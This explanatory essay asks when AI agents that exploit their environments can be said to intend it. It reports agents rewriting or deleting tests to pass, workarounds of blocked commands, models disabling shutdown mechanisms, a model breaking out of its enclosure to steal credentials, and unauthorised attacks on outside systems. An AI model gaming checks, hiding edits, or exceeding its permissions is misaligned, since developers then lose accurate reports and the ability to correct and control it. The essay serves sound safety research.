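# When is it justified to ascribe intent to AI agents that exploit their environments?

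## What happens when an AI agent exploits its environment?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and takes many steps on its own to complete a task, such as writing software or handling customer support. Agents sometimes reach a goal or a passing score in a way their designers did not want. For instance, a programming agent may alter the test that checks its work instead of fixing the faulty program. Researchers disagree about why this happens. Some think that enough trial and error will turn up any loophole, while others think that at least some agents understood the loophole and chose it, perhaps knowing that people would object.

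### How an agent works

The model at the centre of an agent takes in and produces text, and a program called the harness turns some of its output into actions. If the model writes a command to open a file, the harness runs the command and adds the file's contents to the model's next input. This cycle repeats until the model stops or runs out of turns. The environment is everything the agent can observe and act on during the task, including files, programs and the scorer, which is the program or model that decides whether the agent succeeded.

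For programming tasks, the scorer is usually a set of unit tests, short programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with an expected value. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives agents bug reports from real Python projects. A solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the others, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains. The same article distinguishes the transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did, from the outcome, the final state of the environment. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. A scorer checks some part of the transcript or the outcome, and an agent can pass that check without doing the work.

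Many current models also write intermediate text, called the chain of thought, while working towards an answer or action. This text often contains what reads like a reason. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's technical report on a family of models, gives an example in which a model was asked to repair an import fault in pytest, a Python testing tool. The model wrote "Let me check the pytest changelog or GitHub", installed a newer release of pytest and inspected its source code, which already contained the repair.

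### The test-file example

Suppose a developer gives a coding agent a software library that fails two of its forty tests, and tells the agent to make the test suite pass. The agent tries a repair, but the same two tests still fail. It then edits the test file so that the two expected values match what the broken code returns. It runs the suite again and reports that all tests pass, which is true, but the library is still broken.

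The example is hypothetical, but real cases closely resemble it. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, cite a developer who complained that an assistant "just casually deleted my test file". For their own experiments, they altered the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written specification. They told the agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so an agent could pass only by breaking its instructions. On one set of these tasks, built from SWE-bench, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time.

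One of their transcripts closely resembles the hypothetical case. Claude Sonnet 3.7 encountered an altered test that required two references to the same Python class to be different objects. The model reversed the requirement and added a comment explaining that Python keeps only one copy of a class. The comment is correct and the altered test was wrong, but the instructions had forbidden the edit.

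An exploit here is a route the designers did not want to a goal or passing score. The term covers more than the software vulnerabilities that security specialists call exploits. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training agents, describes models that retrieved the finished fix from a project's version history or copied a working implementation from a leftover build folder. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote an object that counted as equal to any string, so that two contradictory tests both passed.

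Reward hacking is earning a reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. It is possible because most rewards are based on proxies. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the example of using passing unit tests as a proxy for working code. Reward hacking is older than language models. One of Rogero's early cases is a boat in a racing game that circles to collect power-ups and never finishes the race.

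Neither term explains why the agent acted as it did or implies that the act was bad. In a flight-booking test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and failed the test as written, although Anthropic judged its solution better for the customer. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that gives models many chances to get round the tests, detects exploits with withheld tests, checks for edited test files, model judges and human review. These methods can show that an agent edited a test file, but not why it did so.

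### What training strengthens

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scorer grades the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) so that whatever earned a high grade becomes more likely. Each training step for *MiMo-V2.6* used about 25,000 attempts, with 16 at each of 1,568 tasks.

The algorithm compares attempts at the same task. In its simplest version, it gives each attempt an "advantage" equal to its reward minus the group's average reward. If 15 attempts fail and earn 0, and in a sixteenth the agent edits the test file, passes and earns 1, the average is 1/16. The sixteenth attempt gets an advantage of +15/16 and each of the others gets −1/16. The algorithm then raises the probability of the text in the sixteenth attempt, including the command that opened the test file, and slightly lowers the probability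 of the text in the others. The calculation uses the text and the score, but not the reason the attempt passed.

Xiaomi's team also discarded groups in which every attempt passed or every attempt failed, since those contain no difference to learn from. Under this common practice, a task too hard for the model ordinarily has no effect on training. But if a single attempt passes by using an exploit, the group stays in training, and the exploit is the only successful behavior to reinforce.

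Developers know that agents exploit their environments and try to prevent it. Xiaomi's team deleted later entries from version histories, cut off network access and gave confirmed hacks zero reward. *Maco-RL* isolated and restored the protected test files so that an agent's edits could not affect the final score. Instructions alone are less effective. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), reinforcement learning on coding tasks produced reward hacking in all four open models tested, and prohibitions in the prompt delayed and reduced it but did not prevent it.

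During an ordinary task, by contrast, the weights stay fixed, but the agent can still search by running a command, reading the result and trying something else. Zhong and colleagues let agents submit up to ten times and told them which tests had failed. Multiple submissions raised the average cheating rate across models from 33% to 38% on one set of tasks.

Trial and error therefore happens both during training and during a task, but an investigator with the transcript of one task can see only what happened in that task. If an agent goes straight to the test file after its first failure, it may have worked out the exploit then, or it may be repeating behavior that training reinforced over thousands of earlier attempts.

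### Two explanations of one edit

According to the search explanation, the agent found the exploit by trying many actions, in training or during the task, and did not choose it for what it would achieve. In the test-file example, this would mean that some training attempts at difficult test suites happened to edit the test files and passed. Training then made such edits more likely in similar situations. The developer's failing suite is a similar situation, so the agent edits the test file. It then reports success because such reports have nearly always followed passing tests.

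The goal-directed explanation is that the agent chose the exploit because it represented the exploit as a means to something it was pursuing. On this account, the agent had an aim, such as getting the test suite to pass, and it changed the two expected values because it represented that this would achieve it.

People who make this claim often add that the agent knew the developer would object, which needs separate evidence. An agent could edit the file deliberately because it believed the test was wrong and the developer would want it corrected. Claude Sonnet 3.7's comment about Python classes is as consistent with that belief as with an excuse. Zhong and colleagues had the same difficulty with Claude Opus 4.1, which appealed to "backward compatibility" to defend code that contradicted its task. They could not say whether the model had crafted the justification on purpose or had misunderstood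 the task.

An agent whose behaviour was formed by search can still have a goal. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which a large model was trained on 80 environments that the researchers knew were hackable. The model learned to cheat there, and afterwards, in simulated security tests, it broke out of its enclosure and stole credentials to get an answer key. The version from before this training never carried out unauthorised attacks. In tests without a clear scorer, or without a rewarded way to misbehave, the trained model appeared well behaved. Memorised tricks would not obviously carry over to new kinds of attack, so it seems likelier that training on many small exploits had produced a more general pursuit of high scores. Judging any single incident requires establishing how the agent came to act at that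 moment, whatever process formed it.

Researchers disagree in the same way about real events. In August 2026, Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported two interpretations of recent incidents. The main incident was a security test in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people online, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, attributed the behaviour to the old problem of reward hacks. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told the magazine. She thinks talk of an AI "going rogue" obscures the role of the people who equipped the agents and set up the conditions.

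Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that developers or users do not want. He emphasised that agents repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorised when those routes appeared useful. Agents from several developers had done so, which suggested to him that the tendency was persistent rather than a quirk of one company's training.

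These positions conflict less than they appear to. Mitchell is largely concerned with responsibility, and an agent that does what someone asked may still be selecting means to an end. Her remark explains the hacking better than it explains the departure from authorised routes. Hobbhahn's evidence fits both explanations, because if several companies reward their agents through scorers with similar gaps, search in training could produce similar behaviour in all of them.

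### Why the answer matters

The right remedy depends on the cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate troubling acts by AI models, considers a model that deletes the code monitoring its actions. If the model was confused, perhaps while trying to make the program run faster, a simple filter that holds back destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If the model meant to escape oversight, it will look for a way round the filter, and the developer needs stronger and more expensive measures. The essay reserves the word "mistake" for harm that an AI system causes unknowingly, and "misalignment" for a bad act that the system knew violated what the user intended.

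Many alarming cases have turned out to be of the milder kind. The essay describes models that disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. They stopped once researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the problems. Gemini 3 Pro, told to use only one specified tool, used others when that tool broke, but stopped once the instructions covered that situation.

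Clearer instructions can also reduce test-file exploits, though the effect varies by model. The loosest prompt that Zhong and colleagues tried asked the agent to pass all tests without modifying them, and the strictest told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. On one set of tasks, switching from the loosest to the strictest prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but cut the rate for OpenAI's o3 only from above 85% to 33%. Making the test files read-only was particularly effective with Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing them, but agents could still cheat in other ways, such as writing code that recognises a particular test and returns the expected answer.

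A workaround by itself is weak evidence of motive. Rogero reports that when the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain GitHub actions, agents tried to get round the block with other commands. An agent knowingly working against its developers would do that, but so would an agent whose training had reinforced several routes to the same answer and that tried the next when the first failed. The developers learn that the block was too weak, but they still don't know whether the agent understood that it reflected what they wanted.

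When Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during security tests, the company at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, which implied that the main fix was to cut the tests off from the internet. It then reran the episodes with altered evidence and found that Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when clues indicated that nobody had authorised it. Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on after edits made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now classes the behaviour as misalignment and is changing how it trains its models as well as how it isolates them.

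## What does it mean to say that an agent intended the exploit?

Anthropic judged its models' break-ins partly by how the models responded to signs that nobody had authorised the attacks. Awareness that an attack is unauthorised is only one of the things people may mean when they say that an agent intended to exploit its environment. Someone who says this about the test-file example could be making any of four claims, listed here from weakest to strongest.

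| Claim | In the test-file example | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| The act achieved the result | Changing the two expected values made the suite pass | An exploit, with or without intent |
| The agent chose the act as a means to the result | It changed the values because it represented that this would make the suite pass | Intent |
| It knew that its users or developers would object | It also represented that the developer wanted working code and would reject the edit | Misalignment |
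| It hid the act, or did it to serve a further goal of its own | It worded its report to keep the developer from looking at the test file, or wanted the pass in order to gain wider access | Scheming, if it covertly pursued a goal that people do not want |

The final state of the files is enough to show that the edit made the test suite pass. But the suite could also have passed without the agent choosing that result, for example if a mistyped command had copied the program's output over the expected values.

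The agent intended the exploit if it chose the edit to get that result, as in the goal-directed explanation. Intent does not require ill will towards the developer.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* distinguishes a mistake from misalignment by what the agent knew. Under this distinction, even a deliberate edit is a mistake if the agent wrongly believed that the developer would approve. Anthropic similarly asks whether a model that complied with a harmful request failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and proceeded anyway.

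Misalignment in this sense also includes harm that the agent foresees but does not aim at. Suppose an agent moves a program to a faster server, foreseeing that the move will cut off an audit log the developer wants to keep. The agent is trying to gain speed, not to disable the log, but it knowingly acts against the developer's wishes.

Scheming also requires the agent to covertly pursue something the developer does not want. In the example, the agent reported that all tests passed and did not mention the edit. If it left the edit out so that the developer would not look, it was scheming on a small scale. If its reports after a passing run never go into such detail, it may have hidden nothing. A further goal is not enough by itself. An agent that wants high scores for their own sake, and openly says that it changed the tests to get one, is misaligned but not scheming.

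The four claims concern what the agent did, what it represented and how that affected its choice, so all four could be true of a system that isn't conscious. Some writers deny that "intent" applies to such systems. *Unsettled Law* (2024), a paper on generative AI and the law, states that a model has no desire or intent to produce anything in particular, because it only makes statistical associations between pieces of text. It then concedes that a model which assesses how to do a task, chooses an outcome and works towards it "starts to feel very much like 'intent'". These descriptions are compatible, because the first is about how the model produces text and the second is about what an agent does using that text.

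### Intended means and foreseen side effects

Philosophers of action distinguish what a person aims at from what the person merely expects to happen. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) identified intentional actions by the answers a person could give to the question "Why?" In her best-known case, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump, works the pump to send poisoned water to a house, and sends the water to kill the people inside. His answer to "Why?" at each step is the purpose that step serves. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* explains, if he replied that he had not been aware of pumping water, he would not have been pumping it intentionally.

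Anscombe also held that nobody can do one thing in order to bring about another while accepting that it won't work. This limits what intentions an investigator can ascribe to an agent. If the agent had read and understood that the scorer restores the original test file before grading, it could still have edited the file, but not in order to raise its grade.

If the man is instead merely paid to pump and keeps pumping after learning about the poison, then according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), he poisons the household intentionally even though he does not intend their deaths. The everyday word "intentionally" thus covers some results a person foresees and accepts, as well as those they are trying to produce.

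Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, distinguished intended effects from merely expected ones. A marathon runner expects to wear down his sneakers but normally does not intend to. One sign is that he will work out how to reach the track on time but is not disposed to work out how to wear down his sneakers. Bratman later applied the distinction to two wartime bombers, in a passage reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*. One bombs a school to terrorise the population. The other bombs a munitions plant, knowing that the blast will kill the children in the school next door. Both expect the deaths, but only the first needs them for his plan to work.

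In the test-file example, the library staying broken is a side effect. The agent has no use for broken code, and if a colleague repaired the library overnight, the agent would have no reason to break it again. The changed values are a means to passing the tests, so if the first attempt to save the file failed, an agent that intended the change would look for another way to make it.

This test can't settle whether an agent intended some results, because they lie too close to the means it used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* calls this the problem of closeness. By changing the two values, the agent also disabled the developer's check on that part of the library. One could say that it intended only to make the numbers match and foresaw the loss of the check, or equally that changing the numbers just is disabling the check. Philosophers have no agreed solution,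 so an incident report is easier to defend if it describes the edit itself before describing it as sabotage.

The same entry describes experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, which showed that people are more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of it. An investigator who already regards the edit as cheating may therefore judge it more deliberate than an identical edit that happened to correct a faulty test.

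According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donald Davidson added that a belief and a desire explain an intentional act only if they also caused it. Suppose Larry goes to the barber because he wants a haircut. He may also want a cream soda and know that the barber sells it, but that is not why he went. A reason can therefore make sense of an act without having caused it. For instance, Claude Sonnet 3.7's correct comment about Python classes would justify its edit whether or not that reasoning led the model to make the edit.

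The belief and desire must also cause the result in the right way. In one of Davidson's cases, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot starts a stampede of wild pigs that tramples the enemy to death. The man wanted the death and caused it, but not in the way he intended. Similarly, an agent that tries to repair the library and accidentally overwrites the expected values doesn't bring about the result in the way it intended.

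One way to find the operative reason is to ask what would have happened without it. If Mary would have eaten her asparagus even if it had tasted bad, but not if it had been unhealthy, then she ate it for her health. A formal definition of intent for AI systems uses the same kind of comparison.

### A definition that researchers can test

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intent in three steps. In the first, an agent intended an outcome of its action if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, Bob would no longer want the fire, so he intended to get the payment. But he would want the fire just as much if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway,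 so he did not intend to destroy the car.

For the test-file example, compare editing the test file with stopping and reporting the two failures. Suppose the agent values a passing suite at 1 and nothing else, so that editing is worth 1 to it and stopping is worth 0. The calculation then runs as follows:

- Guarantee that the suite will pass even if the agent stops. Stopping is now worth 1, the same as editing, so the agent intended the suite to pass.
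- Guarantee that the two expected values will change even if the agent stops, perhaps because a colleague is about to change them. The suite will pass, stopping is again worth 1, and the agent intended the change as a means.
- Guarantee only that the library will stay broken. Stopping is still worth 0, so the agent did not intend to leave the library broken.

The problem of closeness arises again here, because whether the agent intended to disable the check depends on which outcomes we list separately. The agent intended it if the disabled check is the same outcome as the changed values, but not if it is a separate outcome that has no effect on whether the suite passes.

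The second step allows an agent to have several reasons at once. Suppose the agent values a passing test suite at 3 and saving effort at 2, and its alternative to editing is a long repair that it expects to fail. Editing is worth 5 and the repair 0. The repair would be worth 3 if the suite were guaranteed to pass, 2 if the repair were guaranteed to take no effort, and 5 only if both were guaranteed, so the agent intended both outcomes. Ward and colleagues require the smallest set of guaranteed outcomes that makes the repair as good as editing, which excludes irrelevant side effects.

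The third step restricts the guarantee to particular circumstances. If the two tests were unreliable and would have passed on this run whatever the agent did, then the agent did not intentionally cause them to pass on this run. The full condition compares the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, with an alternative it could have followed:

*expected utility of the actual policy ≤ expected utility of the alternative, with the chosen outcomes fixed as the actual policy would have left them*

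The condition must hold for some set of outcomes and circumstances that includes the one in question, and must fail if anything is removed from that set.

These calculations use the agent's beliefs, even where they are false. In a case that Ward and colleagues borrow from philosophy, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but did not intend to kill him in that way. Similarly, an agent that took the test file for an automatically generated record of the program's output could intend to update the record without intending to alter a test. The definition covers only what lawyers call direct intent, and not indirect intent, which extends to side effects that are almost certain, such as the deaths of passengers when someone bombs a plane for the insurance money.

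Because a model's beliefs can't be observed directly, Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version. An investigator guarantees the outcome in the real environment and sees whether the agent changes what it does. They apply this test to CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far right of each level. When other researchers put the coin in front of an agent trained only on normal levels, it still ran to the far end, so it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many positions no longer ran to the far end when the coin was in front of it.

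They also told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It dropped hints and stopped once the user said the word. When the user said "apple" instead, it kept hinting.

The obvious experiment for the test-file example is to rerun the task with the two tests already passing. If the agent now leaves the test file alone, then under the behavioural definition it intended the tests to pass. But an agent with a trained habit of editing the file whenever a test fails would also leave it alone, because the change removes both the need for the edit and the habit's trigger. It would be more informative to leave the failures visible and tell the agent that the scorer will ignore those two tests. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition may ascribe intent to any system that adapts to such changes. The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson set a stricter standard for intentional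 action in animals.

Changing the prompt can also alter more than the investigator meant to. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused once the user added that he already knew how to make it. A naive reading of the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. The added sentence may instead have made GPT-4 recognise what the instructions were for, or changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm.

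Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural version agrees with the belief-based one if the agent is "robustly optimal", meaning that it chooses the best policy under every change to its environment, and if it departs from the alternative only for a strict gain. They note that their formal account assumes a system that uses a causal model of its environment in this way, and that it is unclear how far language models do so. Agents that edit the test file on one run and not on the next are not robustly optimal. The comparison can still be evidence about them if it is between rates over many runs, but it does not prove what the agent intended on any single run.

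### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to ascribe beliefs and goals to a system without first locating them inside it. When a system is too complex to explain practically by its physics or its design, we can treat it as having beliefs and goals and predict that it will do what makes sense given them. Dennett called this the intentional stance. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) contrasts it with accounts in Davidson's tradition, which hold that a reason is an internal state that causes an act. For Dennett, a reason is the best explanation anyone could give of the act.

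Model forensics, the investigation of why a model did something troubling, uses a version of this view. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* defines motivations as simple, easily described factors that help explain a model's behaviour across varied contexts. In its case study, Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic type check to a library and commit a file, but the library was already full of type errors, which blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, the model found a workaround that broke its instructions. Its reasoning often included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work".

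The investigators first asked whether the model was avoiding work or had misunderstood the task. Workarounds became rarer as the number of errors fell, as they should have if the model was avoiding work. When asked about the situation in the third person, the model never advised leaving the errors alone, as it sometimes should have if it had thought that was the right thing to do.

They then looked for signs that it knew the developer would disapprove. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, expecting a model that knew this to choose a narrow review more often after taking a workaround, but found no such pattern. They concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. In terms of the four claims, the agent showed intent, but there was no evidence that it knew people would object. They also warned that the model might have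 recognised the test or been confused by it.

*Model Incrimination*, which reports the same finding about Kimi, relies on agreement between independent experiments because nobody can directly observe a model's true reason for acting. An ascribed motivation is useful only if the behaviour is regular enough to predict. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) divides AI models' errors into a systematic part and an unpredictable part. A goal can help explain the systematic part. If an agent edits the test file on one run, deletes the library on the next and stops for no reason on a third, the developer learns very little from being told that it wants the tests to pass.

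### Objections to ascribing goals

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One common measure is how well a system's behaviour fits the hypothesis that it is pursuing a given goal. In their example of a mouse in a maze with no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so random wandering looks the same as an optimal search. Even when there is cheese, the mouse might want that piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger. The test-file edit is just as ambiguous, because the agent might have been pursuing a passing suite, a high score or an end to the task.

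They argue that looking inside the system does not easily settle the matter, because different internal arrangements can produce the same goal-directed behaviour. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and used classifiers to try to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is limited evidence about large models, since the classifiers were given only raw weights, whereas a method that Rajcic and Søgaard criticise examines a network's activity while it runs.

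They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a modelling framework fits a system, not a property of the system itself. But they are open to using such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions. For an incident investigation, that concession matters more than the conclusion. An agent whose goal is to make the test suite pass will behave differently from one whose goal is a high score when the suite passes but the score stays low, and the investigator can set up that case. If two descriptions of a goal never lead to different predictions, the choice between them should not affect the remedy.

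Another objection is that a language model can play many roles, so no single agent has the intention. GPT-4 tried to make a user say "banana" because a prompt had told it to, and a different prompt would have given it a different aim. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?*, Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated test environments as puzzles that called for unconventional solutions, or as simulations without consequences in which it should play along. It is also unclear how far a model's behaviour reveals the motives of the Assistant, the character it presents to users, because the underlying model may be responding to factors that the character is unaware of.

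A model might be "split-brained", with one internal mechanism producing an act while another represents it as wrong. This possibility is most relevant to misalignment. A model that answers, when asked, that nobody should edit tests to make them pass has the relevant knowledge, but that knowledge may have played no part when the model edited a test file.

Ascribing intent can help predict behavior even if no unified character holds that intent. A developer needs to know what a particular model will do with particular instructions and tools. If the exploit disappears when the prompt assigns a different role, the aim belongs to the role, and changing the prompt may be enough. If it persists across roles, prompts and tasks, the developer has reason to attribute it to the model and change the training. For example, it is useful to know that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated in puzzle environments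 and was hard to stop by prompting, but that the vast majority of the cheating disappeared when it played against a human.

The reply works for prediction but does not settle who is to blame. Stability alone also does not show that an agent chose the exploit as a means, because a habit from training can persist across many contexts. To show that, the behaviour must also vary with what the exploit would achieve. Kimi's workarounds were rarer when there was less work to avoid, which a fixed habit of bypassing every blocked commit would not explain.

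## Can search alone produce an exploit that looks planned?

An exploit that looks planned may be the one success among many attempts, with the failures left unreported. Psychologists faced the same problem when studying animals. In the nineteenth century, the naturalist George Romanes collected reports of cats that opened latched doors and concluded that these cats had a definite idea of how a door works.

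### Cats in puzzle boxes

In *Animal Intelligence* (1898), the psychologist Edward Thorndike tested such claims by shutting hungry cats in boxes with food outside. A cat could open the door with a simple act, such as clawing down a wire loop, turning a button or pressing a latch. The psychologist Eliot Hearst later wrote that many people recognised these studies as the first extended use of experiments to study animal learning.

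Most of Thorndike's cats clawed, bit and squeezed at everything they could reach until some movement happened to open the door. Over further trials the useless movements dropped out and the successful one came sooner. Thorndike thought the pleasure of escaping "stamped in" the movement that had led to it. One cat took 160 seconds to get out of a box with a wire loop, then 30, then 90. From the seventeenth trial on, it never needed more than 10 seconds. To anyone who watched only those last trials, the cat would have seemed to know how the door worked.

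Thorndike argued from the full record that the cats had not worked out how the boxes opened. If a cat had worked out a complicated mechanism, its escape times should have dropped suddenly and stayed low, but they fell gradually. Two cats that had already escaped several times from the box with the latch later failed to get out of it. He also opened one box whenever the cat inside licked itself, and cats learned to lick themselves as soon as he put them in, although licking has nothing to do with opening a door.

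Thorndike also used the experiments to suggest where Romanes's stories came from. Three of eight cats learned to open the latched box reliably after first doing so by accident. He reasoned that three cats in a thousand could easily do the same with an ordinary door, and people would write about those three. "Dogs get lost hundreds of times and no one ever notices it," he complained, but a dog that finds its way from Brooklyn to Yonkers becomes an anecdote.

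### Early exploits by machines

Evolutionary algorithms produce exploits by a similar process of trial and selection. They make many variants of a program, score each one, and copy the best with small random changes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of unexpected results. One algorithm, GenProg, repairs faulty software by evolving versions that pass a set of tests. When researchers gave it a faulty sorting program, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which the tests counted as sorted. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched a set of target files. One variant deleted the files, and every variant then scored perfectly.

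If a coding agent deleted those files today, people would probably ask whether it meant to cheat. The question is unnecessary for GenProg, which only makes random changes and scores the results. Lehman and colleagues write that evolution "lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity".

Search can produce behavior that looks like deception. Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, he measured the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some mutants happened to stop copying when they received them. These mutants passed the test even if they copied faster elsewhere, so their descendants took over.

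Elaborate behaviour can take many millions of attempts to learn. OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) describes a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which the hiders learned to lock away the ramps that the seekers used to get into the hiders' shelter. After about 380 million games, the seekers learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter. The agents received no direct reward for handling objects or exploring.

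These stories prove that search can produce exploits that look planned, but we can't use them to estimate how often it does. Lehman and colleagues selected theirs from 90 submissions for being surprising.

### Where an AI agent's search can happen

Search can still account for exploits by language models, even though these models start with far more knowledge than a randomly changed program. The search can happen while developers train the model, while the agent works on a task, or across many runs of the same task.

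Training allows the most attempts. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs in which small models practised programming problems with loopholes. In one version, the researchers told the model that a function called run_tests() would check its solution but did not show it the function, so the model could write its own version that was easy to pass. Making more attempts at each problem could shorten the time it took for at least half of all attempts to use an exploit. The researchers' explanation is that with more attempts, a rare exploit is more likely to turn up and earn a reward. The time also varied between runs with identical settings, as one would expect if discovery depends partly on luck.

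Training can produce a sequence of behaviour that looks like a strategy. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two small models access to the test function while training them on programming problems. At first, the models rewrote the tests in many attempts but still failed, because the new tests contained checks that their own solutions could not pass. For roughly the next 15 training steps, the models mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success. They then went back to rewriting the tests, but replaced the checks with print statements that could not fail. This pattern appeared in all five repetitions with each model.

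This sequence took place over many separate attempts, with no memory carried over between them and only the updates to the model's weights connecting them. No single agent went through all of it, though a person who did the same would seem to have tried a trick, given it up and come back with a better version.

An agent can also search during a task. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had models play the word-guessing game Wordle with access to files, one of which contained the answer. Each of three models played 20 series of ten games and remembered earlier games in the same series. The models often needed several games to find and use the file, but once they had read it, they almost always read it again. An investigator who looked only at the last game would miss the search that came before it.

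Finally, developers and testers often run the same task many times, and a report may describe only the most striking run. The failed attempts are then in other transcripts, so the agent in the published one seems to go straight to the loophole.

Some exploits need no search by the agent, because the trick was in the model's training data. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles along with an editable file that tested the answers. When they trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat. They then repeated the reinforcement learning with models that had not learned to cheat, but first trained them on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, about 1.2% of which involved cheating. Several of these models began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and one eventually cheated on 96% of puzzles.

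The examples also influenced how the models cheated. The model that reached 96% nearly always overrode the check in the test file, a method the stronger model had used. A model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone instead changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach. So if an exploit closely matches a known trick, an investigator has some reason to suspect that the model recalled it.

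### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that one attempt at a task has a 0.002 chance, or 1 in 500, of hitting a loophole. It misses with probability 0.998. If the attempts are independent, all of 1,000 attempts miss with probability 0.998^1000, or about 14%. The chance that at least one of them finds the loophole is therefore

*1 − 0.998^1000 ≈ 86%*

If an agent has a 0.2% chance of finding a loophole on each attempt, it needs 347 attempts for an even chance of finding it. In a training step for MiMo-V2.6, Xiaomi's team ran 16 attempts at each task, which would give the agent only a 3% chance. But if all 1,568 tasks in that step had such a loophole, the agent would find it in about 49 of them. Training would then reinforce the successful attempts and make later ones more likely to find the loophole, so these figures apply only to the first discovery.

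The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of finding a loophole, but real tasks differ. If half the tasks have a loophole that one attempt hits with probability 0.004 and the other half have none, the average chance is still 0.002, but 1,000 attempts at a randomly chosen task find a loophole only 49% of the time. Research on ordinary problem-solving shows a similar effect. Brown and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Monkeys* that models solve a growing share of problems as they make more attempts at each. But *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes average success across problems as improving along a power law, more slowly than the formula predicts for any single problem.

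These numbers affect how much a single transcript can show. Suppose a company runs a task 1,000 times, and in one run the agent immediately opens the test file and changes the expected values. If an agent with no tendency to look for loopholes has a 0.002 chance of doing this in each run, the company should expect about two such runs. If the company ran the task only once, the same transcript would be much more surprising from such an agent. An investigator who knows the number of runs can allow for this by comparing how probable the evidence is under each explanation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, recommends that reports of reward hacking state the number of independent runs.

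Blind search is a much less plausible explanation when an exploit requires several unlikely steps. If it takes five steps in the right order, and the agent has a 1 in 10 chance of taking each, one attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding. In a thousand attempts, the agent has only about a 1% chance of finding the exploit. Search is a good explanation of such a case only if something made the steps easier to find, such as a reward for each step, a recalled example or an ability to predict what the steps will do.

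### What the explanations predict

An agent may have found the exploit by searching during the task, acted from habit or recalled a trick, or chosen the exploit as a means to an end. An investigator can compare these explanations, which in their simplest forms predict different behaviour.

| | Search during the task | Habit or recalled trick | Choice as a means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | Many, in no particular order | Few or none | Few, with each attempt using what the last one revealed |
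| Success over repeated tasks | Gradual | High from the start | Sudden, once the agent learns how the scorer works |
| Changed environment | The agent has to search again | The agent repeats the old act or finds no exploit | The agent finds a different act with the same result |
| Exploit no longer useful | The agent tries it less and less | The agent keeps using it | The agent stops once it learns of the change |

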